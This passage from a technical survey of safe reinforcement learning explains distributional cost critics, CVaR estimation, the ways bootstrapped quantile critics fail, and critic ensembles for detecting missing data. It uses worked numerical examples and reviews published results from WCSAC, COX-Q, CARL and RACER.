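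A designer can measure how much warning the recovery behaviour needs by replaying simulated episodes that end in a fall, starting the recovery 5, 10, 15 or more steps before the fall, and recording how often it works. Suppose recovery nearly always works when it starts at least 15 steps before the fall and rarely works when it starts later. If sensing and computation take 2 steps, and requiring three high readings in a row adds 2 more, the first high reading has to come at least 19 steps before the fall.

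H should be somewhat larger than that. Near the edge of its window, a predictor can't distinguish a fall in 18 steps from one in 20, so its output is intermediate. A horizon of 25 steps would leave a margin of six. H should be calculated in seconds and then converted to steps, because 25 steps last half a second at 50 steps per second but two and a half seconds at 10.

With a much longer horizon, more chance events fall between the state and the outcome, so the labels become noisier and more ordinary-looking states are labeled 1. This fits the overcaution that Ju, Peters and Arenz saw at H = 50.

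The last step is to check both the shortest and the average warning times on falls held out of training. The average can be 30 steps even when a tenth of all warnings arrive too late, and an average over detected falls excludes those the predictor missed. If recovery takes longer than any workable H allows, a better classifier won't help, and the agent needs an estimate that includes costs beyond the window.

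## Building a distributional cost critic

A critic's estimate has no cut-off at H steps, so it includes later falls. A designer can take the mean, CVaR or any other summary of the cost-to-go from a single distributional critic. The drawback is that the critic has to learn mostly by bootstrapping.

### The distributional Bellman equation

An ordinary critic relies on the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = E[c + γQ(s′, a′)], which splits the expected future cost into the cost of this step and the expected cost from the next state and action onward. The distributional version leaves out the average:

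C(s, a) =ᴰ c + γC(s′, a′)

C(s, a) is the random cost-to-go, and =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that we can compute the right-hand side by taking the distribution for every possible pair of next state and action, multiplying its values by γ, adding c, and mixing the results in proportion to the probability of each pair.

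For action B from the first section, without discounting, the state one step before the possible fall leads to a fall with probability 0.1 (a cost of exactly 100) and to safety with probability 0.9 (a cost of exactly 0). Mixing these outcomes gives a cost distribution of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Earlier steps add no cost, so this distribution passes back unchanged to the moment of choice. A mean critic would pass back 10, a cost that B never has.

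A distribution can have any shape, but a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so the designer has to choose a finite summary of the distribution.

### Bins, quantiles and sampled levels

C51, named after its 51 bins, fixes a set of evenly spaced cost values and learns the probability of each. The bootstrapped target rarely lands exactly on a bin. With bins from 0 to 100, spaced 2 apart, a discounted cost of 0.99 × 100 = 99 falls midway between 98 and 100, so those two bins each get half its probability. This split keeps the mean right but adds a little spread at every step, and Rowland and colleagues found that it makes the method overestimate variance. The designer also has to know the range of costs in advance, because any cost above the top bin is counted as the top bin's value.

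QR-DQN instead fixes the probabilities and learns the cost values. Each of its K outputs has probability 1/K, and output k estimates the quantile at level τ = (2k − 1)/(2K), the midpoint of its share of the probability. The cost range doesn't have to be set in advance.

The critic learns each quantile by minimizing an asymmetric loss, called the quantile loss. Let δ be the target minus the prediction. The loss is τ|δ| when the prediction is too low and (1 − τ)|δ| when it is too high. For τ = 0.95, training raises the prediction with weight 0.95 when it is too low and lowers it with weight 0.05 when it is too high. These updates balance when 19 in 20 targets lie below the prediction, which is the definition of the 95% quantile.

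The implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level, so one network covers every level between 0 and 1. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe its training. Applied to costs, one update goes as follows:

1. Take a stored step (s, a, c, s′) and let the current policy pick the next action a′.
2. Draw N levels τᵢ for the prediction and N levels τ′ⱼ for the target, all at random between 0 and 1.
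3. Compute N² errors, one for each pair: δᵢⱼ = c + γC(s′, a′) at level τ′ⱼ, minus C(s, a) at level τᵢ.
4. Apply the quantile loss for level τᵢ to each error and adjust the network to reduce the total.

In practice, both QR-DQN and IQN usually replace the absolute error with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and so makes training more stable. The quantile Huber loss is

ρ(δ) = |τ − 1{δ < 0}| × L(δ)/κ

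where 1{δ < 0} is 1 for a negative error and 0 otherwise. L(δ) is ½δ² if |δ| ≤ κ, and κ(|δ| − ½κ) if the error is larger. The threshold κ is usually 1.

This change can make the critic underestimate rare costs. If all the errors are smaller than κ, the loss is purely quadratic, and its minimum is an expectile, a lopsided version of the mean, instead of a quantile. Suppose a cost of 1 occurs with probability 0.1. The 95% quantile is 1, but with κ = 1 the output settles at 0.68. One step earlier, bootstrapping treats 0.68 as a possible outcome, so the top output there is even lower. Rowland and colleagues showed that when a critic learns expectiles this way, its whole distribution shrinks to a single point. CVaR then equals the mean, which defeats the purpose of learning a distribution.

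### Reading CVaR from the critic

A quantile critic computes CVaR at level α by averaging its outputs for quantile levels above 1 − α. An IQN draws random levels between 1 − α and 1 and averages its outputs at those levels.

The simplest alternative is a Gaussian critic, which learns only a mean and a variance and assumes a bell curve. Its CVaR has a closed form:

CVaR_α = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Q is the mean, V is the variance, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The multiplier of the standard deviation √V is 0 at α = 1, about 0.80 at α = 0.5 and about 1.755 at α = 0.1.

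B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. A Gaussian critic that gets both exactly right estimates B's CVaR at 0.1 as 10 + 1.755 × 30 = 63, but the true value is 100.

A quantile critic with 32 outputs does better, but the result depends on how the designer averages them. The critic's four highest quantile levels are 0.891, 0.922, 0.953 and 0.984. B's cost jumps from 0 to 100 at level 0.9, so three outputs are 100 and the other 29 are 0. The worst tenth of 32 outputs is 3.2 outputs. Rounding up and averaging the top four gives 75, while weighting the fourth by 0.2 gives 94. The remaining error arises because three outputs out of 32 represent a probability of 0.094 instead of 0.1.

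Rarer events are harder to capture. Suppose the chance of the cost of 100 is 1%. The jump is now at level 0.99, above the level of the highest output, so all the outputs of an exact 32-quantile critic are zero. Its CVaR and mean are therefore both zero, while an ordinary mean critic would correctly output 1. The top output first switches from 0 to 100 at 51 quantiles, which raises the critic's mean from 0 to about 2.

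| Summary, each one exact | B: mean | B: CVaR at 0.1 | 1% version: mean | 1% version: CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 63 | 1 | 18 |
| 32 quantiles, fractional weight | 9.4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 bins from 0 to 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

The Gaussian estimate is too low for B and too high for the rarer event, so no fixed correction would fix both. Bins do well here because the costs of 0 and 100 fall exactly on bins, and a bin can hold any probability, however small. An IQN has no highest quantile level, but only one in a hundred of the levels used in training is above 0.99, and the network has to learn a sudden jump from those few samples.

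### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) and a critic on stored experience, and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Its usual safety version, SAC-Lagrangian, adds a cost critic. The policy then maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. The weight λ rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

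*WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) replaced the expected cost with CVaR in both the policy's objective and the rule for λ. It became a starting point for later distributional cost critics, including ORAC, which a later section covers with the training constraints.

The first version uses a Gaussian critic with one network for the mean and another for the variance. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. The variance has its own recursion, which simplifies to

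V = γ²(E[V′] + Var[Q′])

V′ and Q′ are the variance and mean at the next state and action. So the uncertainty about future cost is the average uncertainty remaining after the next step, plus the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the next state and action. The training loss is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation.

Yang and colleagues tested this version in a small navigation task with one hazard, a budget of 15, three training runs per method and 300 test episodes. SAC-Lagrangian met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 14.3, but the mean cost in its worst tenth of episodes was 141.8. Those episodes contributed about 14.2 of the 14.3 overall mean, so they produced almost all of the cost, much as they do for action B. WCSAC with α = 0.1 had a mean cost of 1.4 and a worst-tenth mean of 14.3, just inside the budget. Its reward was lower,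 at −0.43 compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian.

The results for the other settings fit the theory less well. With α = 0.9, the multiplier of the standard deviation is only 0.195, so WCSAC should behave almost like SAC-Lagrangian. But its mean cost was 4.2, less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's, and its reward was higher. Three training runs are too few to tell how much of that difference is due to chance.

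In a follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) added an IQN version of the critic and compared it with the Gaussian one. They first tested both on a toy game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each of up to 100 missions, and the cost is the number of traces left behind. When every spy completes all the missions, the total cost roughly follows a bell curve, and both critics kept CVaR within the budget. In a variant where unsuccessful spies retire after five missions, the total costs form two separate groups. There, the IQN version stayed within the budget at every α, but the Gaussian version did so only for α between 0.7 and 1. Below 0.7, it exceeded the budget by more as α fell, as expected from a critic that underestimates the tail.

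The harder tests came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In PointGoal, a simple robot must reach a goal without entering hazards, and in CarButton, a car must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. Both tasks used a budget of 25, ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes. "Worst half" in the table is CVaR at 0.5. PPO-Lagrangian is an older method that limits mean cost and learns only from fresh data.

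| Method | PointGoal: mean cost | Worst half | Reward | CarButton: mean cost | Worst half | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 23.1 | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| IQN, α = 1 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5 | 30.1 | 17.8 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 0.5 |

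The IQN version with α = 0.5 is the only one that keeps its worst half within the budget in both tasks. Much of the IQN critic's advantage came from better estimates of the mean rather than the tail. At α = 1, both critics use only the mean, and the Gaussian version is identical to SAC-Lagrangian, yet the IQN version met both budgets while the Gaussian version exceeded them by 60% and 160%.

The Gaussian results at α = 0.5 suggest the same thing. In PointGoal, the worst half of episodes had an average cost of 38.3 and the better half must have averaged 36.2, so the policy had very little spread to reduce and was well over budget even in nearly typical episodes. Yang and colleagues report that λ quickly fell to a small value in these runs, so the critic must have been rating an unsafe policy as safe. They suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they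 did not test this explanation.

In PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't learn a cost distribution, also met the budget on average and earned more reward than either IQN version. In CarButton, the IQN version with α = 0.5 was safe largely because it achieved so little. Its reward was 0.6, compared with 21.4 for SAC without a cost limit.

To compare the critic's discounted estimates with the episode budget, Yang and colleagues multiply the budget by (1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T), where T is the maximum episode length. This assumes cost arrives evenly over the episode. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. The Huber threshold in these experiments was 1, or 40% of the converted budget. In a third task with a budget of 8, the converted budget was 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the quadratic part of the loss covered most of the relevant costs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge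 that the Huber loss can bias the distribution, but they leave the size of the bias to future work.

### Why bootstrapped quantiles can be wrong

The table of exact summaries makes the quantile critic look better than it is. It assumes the critic starts from the true distribution, but a bootstrapped critic starts from its own summary at the next step, which has already lost information.

Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at the next step are enough to compute its values now. The mean is Bellman closed, and so are the mean and variance together. They proved that among finite sets of statistics that are averages of some function of the outcome, only moments (the averages of C, C², C³ and so on) are Bellman closed. The statistics behind C51 are not, and neither is a finite set of quantiles. A Gaussian critic can therefore learn the exact mean and variance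 even when the costs don't follow a Gaussian distribution. A quantile critic can represent two separate groups of outcomes, but it may never learn the right quantiles, even with unlimited data and a table in place of a neural network.

The loss can be total. Consider again the robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, and so a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. Let a fall cost 100 and end the episode, and leave out discounting. At the last step, a critic with 32 quantiles sees a 0.1% chance of a cost, far above its top level of 0.984, so all its outputs are 0. One step earlier, the target mixes a 0.1% chance of falling now with a next-step distribution that is entirely 0, and the outputs are again all 0. The same happens at every step back to the start, where the critic reports no risk at all. A mean critic would report 63. An exact 32-quantile summary of the true distribution would have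 20 of its outputs at 100, so the number of quantiles isn't the problem at the start of the episode. The problem is that bootstrapping discards the same small probability 1,000 times. Even with 200 quantiles, the number QR-DQN uses, the top level is 0.9975 and the result is still zero. (The Huber loss lets some of the cost through, with a bias of its own.)

Using more quantiles eventually reduces the error. Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error across K quantiles is at most 2R(5 − 2γ)/((1 − γ)²K), where R is the largest possible reward or cost in one step. But this bound is far too loose to be a practical guarantee. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,900 for 32 quantiles, although the discounted total being predicted can't exceed 100, and it takes 60,400 quantiles to bring the bound down to 1. They also note that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice,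 so the falling robot example shows a risk with rare costs spread over many steps rather than a typical result.

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) later proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the learning process converges, with probability 1, to fixed points of a related set of exact calculations. There may be several such points, and none has to be the true distribution, so a stable training curve is weak evidence that a quantile critic is right.

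One remedy is to rebuild a full distribution from the stored statistics before each bootstrapping step. In the 2019 experiments, this greatly reduced the error of quantiles learned with the Huber loss. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that IQN has the same underlying limitation, and that rebuilding the distribution can require solving systems of equations that take a lot of computation. Other methods avoid the problem by storing a set of sample outcomes instead of statistics.

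Another remedy is to bootstrap less often. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) train a quantile critic on a weighted mix of targets that follow the recorded episode for one, two, three or more steps before using the critic's own estimate. Chen and colleagues made the same compromise for warning times. For the falling robot, a target that follows 100 real steps includes a 10% chance of a fall, which 32 quantiles can represent. However, these targets are noisier, and old data must be reweighted because the current policy would choose some of the recorded actions more or less often. Kim and colleagues report 1.78 times fewer constraint violations than competing methods on Safety Gym, but their algorithm also changes how the policy is updated, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

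### CVaR of a whole episode

Even with a perfect critic, choosing the action with the lowest CVaR in each state may not give the policy with the lowest CVaR over the whole episode, whereas the same approach does give the best policy for mean cost.

The following example adapts one from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022). With probability 0.7, an episode ends immediately at no cost. Otherwise, the agent has to choose between a certain cost of 90 and a gamble that costs 100 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The designer wants to minimise CVaR at 0.2.

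At the moment of choice, the gamble's worst fifth consists entirely of 100s, so its CVaR is 100. The certain cost has a CVaR of 90 and looks safer. Measured from the start of the episode, the gamble's probability of a cost of 100 is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The worst fifth then combines a 0.09 probability of cost 100 with a 0.11 probability of cost 0, for a CVaR of 45. The certain cost occurs with probability 0.3 and fills the whole worst fifth, for a CVaR of 90. Choosing by CVaR at each step therefore doubles the CVaR of the episode and triples the mean cost, from 9 to 27.

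*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes two targets. Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the total cost, and is easier to interpret. Dynamic CVaR applies it again at every step, so it has a Bellman equation and its choices stay consistent over time. Lim and Malik proved that the common practice of learning a distribution and then picking the action with the best CVaR in each state can fail to reach the best policy under either definition. The same objection applies to WCSAC for static CVaR, because its policy minimises CVaR from every stored state as if an episode started there.

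To optimise static CVaR, an agent generally has to remember what has already happened. An earlier method by Bäuerle and Ott rewrites CVaR as the minimum over a threshold z:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α }

For a fixed z, the agent minimises the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds z. At each step it subtracts the latest cost from z and divides the result by γ, so the current threshold is the remaining tolerable cost. The method then resets the starting z to the (1 − α) quantile of the new policy's cost and repeats. In the example, with z = 0, the expected excess is 30 for the gamble and 90 for the certain cost, so the agent correctly gambles. A drawback is that the threshold becomes part of the state, so the agent may need to experience the same situation under many thresholds.

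Lim and Malik keep only one distribution per state and action, and compute the expected excess from its quantiles for whatever threshold applies. In a four-state test with known answers, their method beat step-by-step choice at every α they tried. For α between about 0.63 and 0.83, step-by-step choice was too cautious in the last decision state because it did not account for rewards already collected. In three training runs on the Atari game *Asterix*, step-by-step choice did worse than ignoring risk, on both the mean and CVaR. These tests all used rewards rather than costs, so the relevant tail was the lower one.

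Lim and Malik proved that the right distribution is a fixed point of their corrected update but left open whether training reaches it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticizes this gap and notes that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in one spread to the other. Its alternative is proven to converge and also handles other risk measures. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that Lim and Malik's theory covers only problems where some policy that ignores the past is optimal. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most policy-gradient methods for CVaR still search only among policies that ignore the past, which do not always include an optimal one.

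Averaging over starting states creates a related gap. Zhang and Weng constrain the average of the CVaRs from each start and describe this as the more cautious choice. It is more cautious than taking the CVaR of an averaged cost, but not more cautious than taking the CVaR across episodes. In the first section's example, where one layout in ten is hazardous, the average of the CVaRs is 10, while the CVaR at 0.1 across episodes is 100.

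### Dropping the lowest cost quantiles

Training a policy against a learned critic also pushes the cost estimates down. Training favors actions with low estimated cost, so it tends to select those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Bootstrapping then carries these underestimates back to earlier states.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an algorithm that counters this bias. It trains five quantile critics for cost, pools and sorts their outputs, and drops the lowest few before using the rest as a training target. For reward, where the bias is in the opposite direction, it drops the highest outputs instead. The designer can adjust the correction by choosing how many outputs to drop. The five critics also form an ensemble whose disagreement guides exploration.

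Removing low values raises the average only if the pool also contains higher values. If five critics with 25 outputs each represent B exactly, 10 of the 125 pooled outputs are 100 and the rest are 0, for a mean of 8. Dropping five zeros raises the mean to 8.3, still short of the true 10. If every critic has missed the risk, all 125 outputs are 0 and dropping some of them leaves the mean at 0.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on three groups of tasks. In four running tasks with a speed limit, its test costs soon fell to nearly zero, and its costs during data collection stayed below the budget, which they report as 5 per episode in the main text but 25 in the appendix. In five navigation tasks with a budget of 10, training and test costs both ended below the budget, with rewards equal to or higher than those of competing methods. COX-Q initially underestimated costs in the navigation tasks,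 but the bias converged to zero, while the other methods' estimates stayed too cautious or unstable.

These results are good evidence for pooled quantile critics, but poor evidence for dropping the lowest cost outputs. COX-Q dropped them only in the running tasks, not in navigation or driving. In navigation, where costs are sparse, Li and colleagues found that dropping too many outputs could slow learning, so they used CVaR instead to make the policy cautious. Their ablations vary the exploration method and always keep the pooled critics, so no experiment compares COX-Q with and without the correction.

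In the driving tasks, a simulated car had to overtake on a highway or turn left across traffic where there were no traffic signals. The table gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs. CAL uses conservative estimates of mean cost, and the ORAC version here uses the same kind of pooled critics as COX-Q.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC with pooled critics | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
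| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

Both methods with pooled quantile critics had fewer collisions than either method without them. ORAC's car ran out of time in 887 overtaking runs, while COX-Q's never did, which makes ORAC's overtaking figure less impressive. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so the small differences at the two junctions could be due to chance.

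The driving critics had 25 quantiles each, with a top level of 0.98. At the intersection, COX-Q's car collided or left the road in 14 of the 2,000 runs, or 0.7%. An exact 25-quantile critic would therefore output zero cost at the start of a typical run, and pooling five of them wouldn't help, because all five use the same levels. Each critic would need at least 72 quantiles to register a risk that small, and more if bootstrapping loses some of the cost signal as it passes back to earlier states.

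## Adding an ensemble to detect missing data

A critic trained on ten thousand safe steps beside a ledge predicts a cost of zero there, but so may a critic with no training data from ledges. A single critic's distribution doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. An ensemble, often of four or five critics, can do so if its members' predictions differ where data are missing.

### How members come to differ

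Five networks with the same starting weights, data and training order would end up identical, so the designer has to make them differ.

The simplest way to make the networks disagree where data are missing is to start each from different random weights. Before training, the networks compute unrelated functions. Training brings their outputs closer together in states that the data cover, but does little to bring them together elsewhere. *SEVI* (2026) trains five safety critics this way as a baseline for its own method, a single network that outputs both a risk and an uncertainty.

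The members can also train on different samples of the data. *BCPPO* (2026) combines different starting weights with random masks that hide part of the data from each critic. (Statisticians call such resampling the bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping from the next state's estimate.) Suppose an agent has tried action B ten times and fallen once, and each member trains on ten tries drawn from those ten with replacement. About 35% of such samples contain no fall, 39% contain one and 26% contain more, so the members' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.095. With 1,000 tries and 100 falls, the standard deviation is a tenth of that, so disagreement between these members does measure how much data there is.

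However, resampling can't add an event that the data lack. If the agent has tried B only five times and never fallen, no resample contains a fall, and all five members can predict zero.

When the members bootstrap, training them toward a shared target can hide missing data. Suppose a path always leads to a junction, and the data contain many trips along the path but few beyond the junction. At the junction, five members predict failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.39. If each member trains on its own next-step estimate, without discounting, the members learn these same five values for the path and still disagree. If all five train toward their average, they all learn 0.10 for the path, so they agree there even though data beyond the junction are still scarce.

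### Splitting the variance

Those two sets of predictions, the scattered five and the unanimous 0.10, have the same mean. They also have the same total variance, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here. The variance splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is member i's prediction and p̄ is the mean. The first part is the variance within members, usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the variance between members, usually read as epistemic uncertainty. The two parts are 0.069 and 0.021 for the scattered predictions, and 0.09 and 0 for the unanimous ones.

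The split depends on the formula, though. The first section gave a version for distributional critics that compares members quantile by quantile. For the scattered predictions, this version gives 0.061 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.029 for aleatoric, so the epistemic share rises from under a quarter to two thirds. Designers can compare states using either formula, but a statement like "23% of the uncertainty is epistemic" is meaningful only if it specifies the formula used.

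### Combining the predictions

An alarm or a training algorithm usually needs one number, and the rule for producing it determines whether disagreement has any effect.

| Rule | Scattered predictions | Unanimous predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 0.245 | 0.10 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Share of members above 0.05 | 1 in 5 | 5 in 5 |
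| Share of members above 0.25 | 1 in 5 | none |
| Share of members above 0.5 | none | none |
| CVaR at 0.4 across members | 0.215 | 0.10 |

Averaging the members' predictions ignores their disagreement, which is sometimes reasonable. If each member is equally likely to be right, the probability of failure is 0.10 in both cases, so an agent that minimizes only expected cost in a single decision should treat them alike. But there are two good reasons to be more careful when the predictions are scattered. More data might resolve the disagreement, so it may be worth slowing down to collect some. Also, training a policy against the mean will favor actions whose risks the ensemble underestimates, as it does with a single critic.

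The maximum depends only on the member with the highest prediction, and it rises with the size of the ensemble. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the maximum is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value for two members, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

Adding k standard deviations to the mean lets the designer choose the degree of caution, but the result can exceed 1, so it is a score rather than a probability. In a small ensemble, k = 2 is already cautious. No member of a group of five can be more than two standard deviations above the group's mean, so the score is never lower than the highest prediction. *BCPPO* penalises the policy for the standard deviation alone, because its training objective already includes the mean predicted cost and would otherwise count it twice.

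CVaR across members lies between the mean and the maximum. With five members, CVaR at level 0.4 is the average of the two worst predictions. At 0.2 or below it equals the maximum, because one member is already a fifth of the ensemble. Ju, Peters and Arenz use this rule for their walking robot, and also use the standard deviation to control how strongly the safety filter acts.

The share of members above a threshold ignores how large each prediction is, so changing the threshold can reverse which ensemble looks more dangerous. At a threshold of 0.05, the unanimous ensemble's share is five times the scattered one's, but at 0.25 only the scattered ensemble has any members above the threshold.

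*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARL, an algorithm that uses the share rule. CARL trains an ensemble of models (five in most tasks, three in one) to predict both the next state and the chance of a catastrophe. Training takes place in varied simulations where catastrophes do no harm, and the agent then adapts to an unfamiliar environment where they do. To score a plan, CARL finds the share of members that put the chance of catastrophe above 0.5 at each step, adds up these shares, and subtracts a penalty based on the total. If even one member does so at one step, the score falls by at least 10,000 points, whereas completing the driving task adds a bonus of 100. In practice, one such prediction is enough to rule out a plan unless every alternative also has at least one.

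In the driving task, the training cars were 0.05 to 0.1 wide, and the widest test car was 0.2. CARL was the only method that got this car around the corner. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made the rule more pessimistic, but the results got worse. The car often didn't turn, and it sometimes hit other road boundaries that it hadn't encountered in training. Raising the threshold to 0.75 caused the most collisions with wide cars but worked best with familiar ones. A more pessimistic rule therefore isn't always safer, because the cautious alternative may carry risks that the ensemble doesn't predict.

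### An early test on unfamiliar levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) tested whether ensembles prevent catastrophes in environments the agent has never seen. The first test used five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell and one goal. A single DQN trained on 1,000 grids still walked into lava on new ones. Averaging nine independently trained DQNs reduced these catastrophes, because when one DQN wrongly rated moving into lava highest, the others usually outweighed its error.

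The second test used a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. On new levels, combining the five agents by majority vote or averaging led to slightly fewer catastrophes than using a single agent when there were 10 training levels, but made almost no difference with the larger sets. The researchers suspect that combining agents worked less well than on the grid because the harm comes later. A fatal move on the grid causes harm immediately, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air.

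They then used the ensemble to warn of catastrophes. Each of the five agents had a value function, which estimates future reward, and the alarm score was a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates. When the agents had trained on only 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step on 1,000 new levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on 25 levels.

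If the spread reflects missing data, the benefit should shrink with more training levels, as it did. But each of the five agents had a different policy, and each value function estimated the future of its own policy. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how the agents played rather than from a lack of data. Kenton and colleagues don't separate these two causes.

### Ensembles of distributional critics

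In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small off-road car to drive fast without rolling over. They used an ensemble of critics, each learning a distribution over fixed bins, as C51 does. The critics predict reward, and a rollover ends the episode, so a possible rollover appears as a small chance of very low reward. Each critic bootstraps from a delayed copy of itself, which preserves the critics' disagreement as it passes back to earlier states. The method pools the critics' distributions with equal weight and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of the pooled distribution.

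Pooling makes CVaR at least as pessimistic as the average member. For costs, the proof follows from the formula that defines CVaR as a minimum over a threshold z. At any fixed z, the pool's value is the average of the members' values, and the minimum of an average can't be lower than the average of the minimums. (The paper's printed proof adds the random variables together instead of pooling their distributions, but the theorem is correct.)

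Suppose a failure costs 100 and the five members give it the scattered probabilities from before. Their CVaRs at 0.1 are 20, 30, 20, 40 and 100, which average 42. The pool gives a failure probability of 0.10, so its CVaR is 100, more than double that average, because of a single pessimistic member.

The unanimous ensemble also has a pooled CVaR of 100, so this rule penalises chance and ignorance without distinguishing between them. Pooling adds caution when critics disagree about whether the worst cases will happen, but it may add none when they disagree about how bad those cases are. For example, if two critics both give a crash a probability of 0.1 but one predicts a cost of 50 and the other 150, the pool's CVaR is 100, the same as the average of their separate CVaRs.

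The table gives the number of failures during 250,000 steps of simulated training, averaged over five runs. In the cheetah task, a two-legged runner has to stay upright. The speed limits in the last row are part of the method, which allows higher speeds only as the critics' predictions about them become more certain.

| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 |
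| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 152 | 26 |

Removing epistemic uncertainty raised failures by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. That version still had fewer than half as many failures as SAC, so most of the improvement came from CVaR and the speed limits. The ablation doesn't isolate the ensemble's effect, because the method also accounts for epistemic uncertainty through a training term that widens the predicted distribution for actions beyond the speed limit.

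In one recorded rollover, only one ensemble member predicted the failure beforehand. The mean predicted reward stayed high, while CVaR fell sharply. On the physical car, failures during training fell from four to two and the final speed rose from 2.92 to 3.32 metres per second. The drop in failures is exactly half, not more than half as the paper's introduction says, and counts this small are weak evidence either way.

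### Taking the maximum of four critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses an ensemble of four critics that each predict mean cost-to-go. The policy adapts to a new task by taking its record of recent episodes as input, while its parameters stay fixed. A shield then adjusts the policy's choice of action. For each candidate action, it takes the highest of the four cost estimates, subtracts the remaining budget to get the predicted excess x, and multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ.

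If the remaining budget is 5 and the critics predict 3, 4, 4 and 7, the highest prediction gives an overspend of 2, and the weight falls to 14% of its original value. Using the mean prediction, 4.5, would give no penalty. During training, each critic's target uses the maximum of two critics drawn at random with replacement, so the targets are partly shared and tend to be too high.

Adding the shield to the same policy reduced mean cost in a dark-room navigation task from 1.66 to 0.87 per episode and raised reward from 0.62 to 0.90. For a simulated four-legged runner, cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and reward rose from 248 to 324. The cheetah's cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but its reward also fell, from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues attribute this caution to errors in the model that predicts the next state, which were largest in that task.

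Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the combined critic is as pessimistic as intended. A pessimistic estimate should be at least as high as the cost of the current step plus the discounted estimate for the best available next action. The maximum failed this check on 10% to 30% of steps, depending on the task. It passed more often than the mean in three tasks (90% against 79% for a simulated car) and less often in the other two. The maximum can pass less often because it raises the next step's estimate as well as the current one. They varied the shielding rule and the number of candidate actions, but they don't report how the agent behaves when the shield uses the mean, so the benefit of using the maximum instead is unknown.

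### Overestimating on purpose

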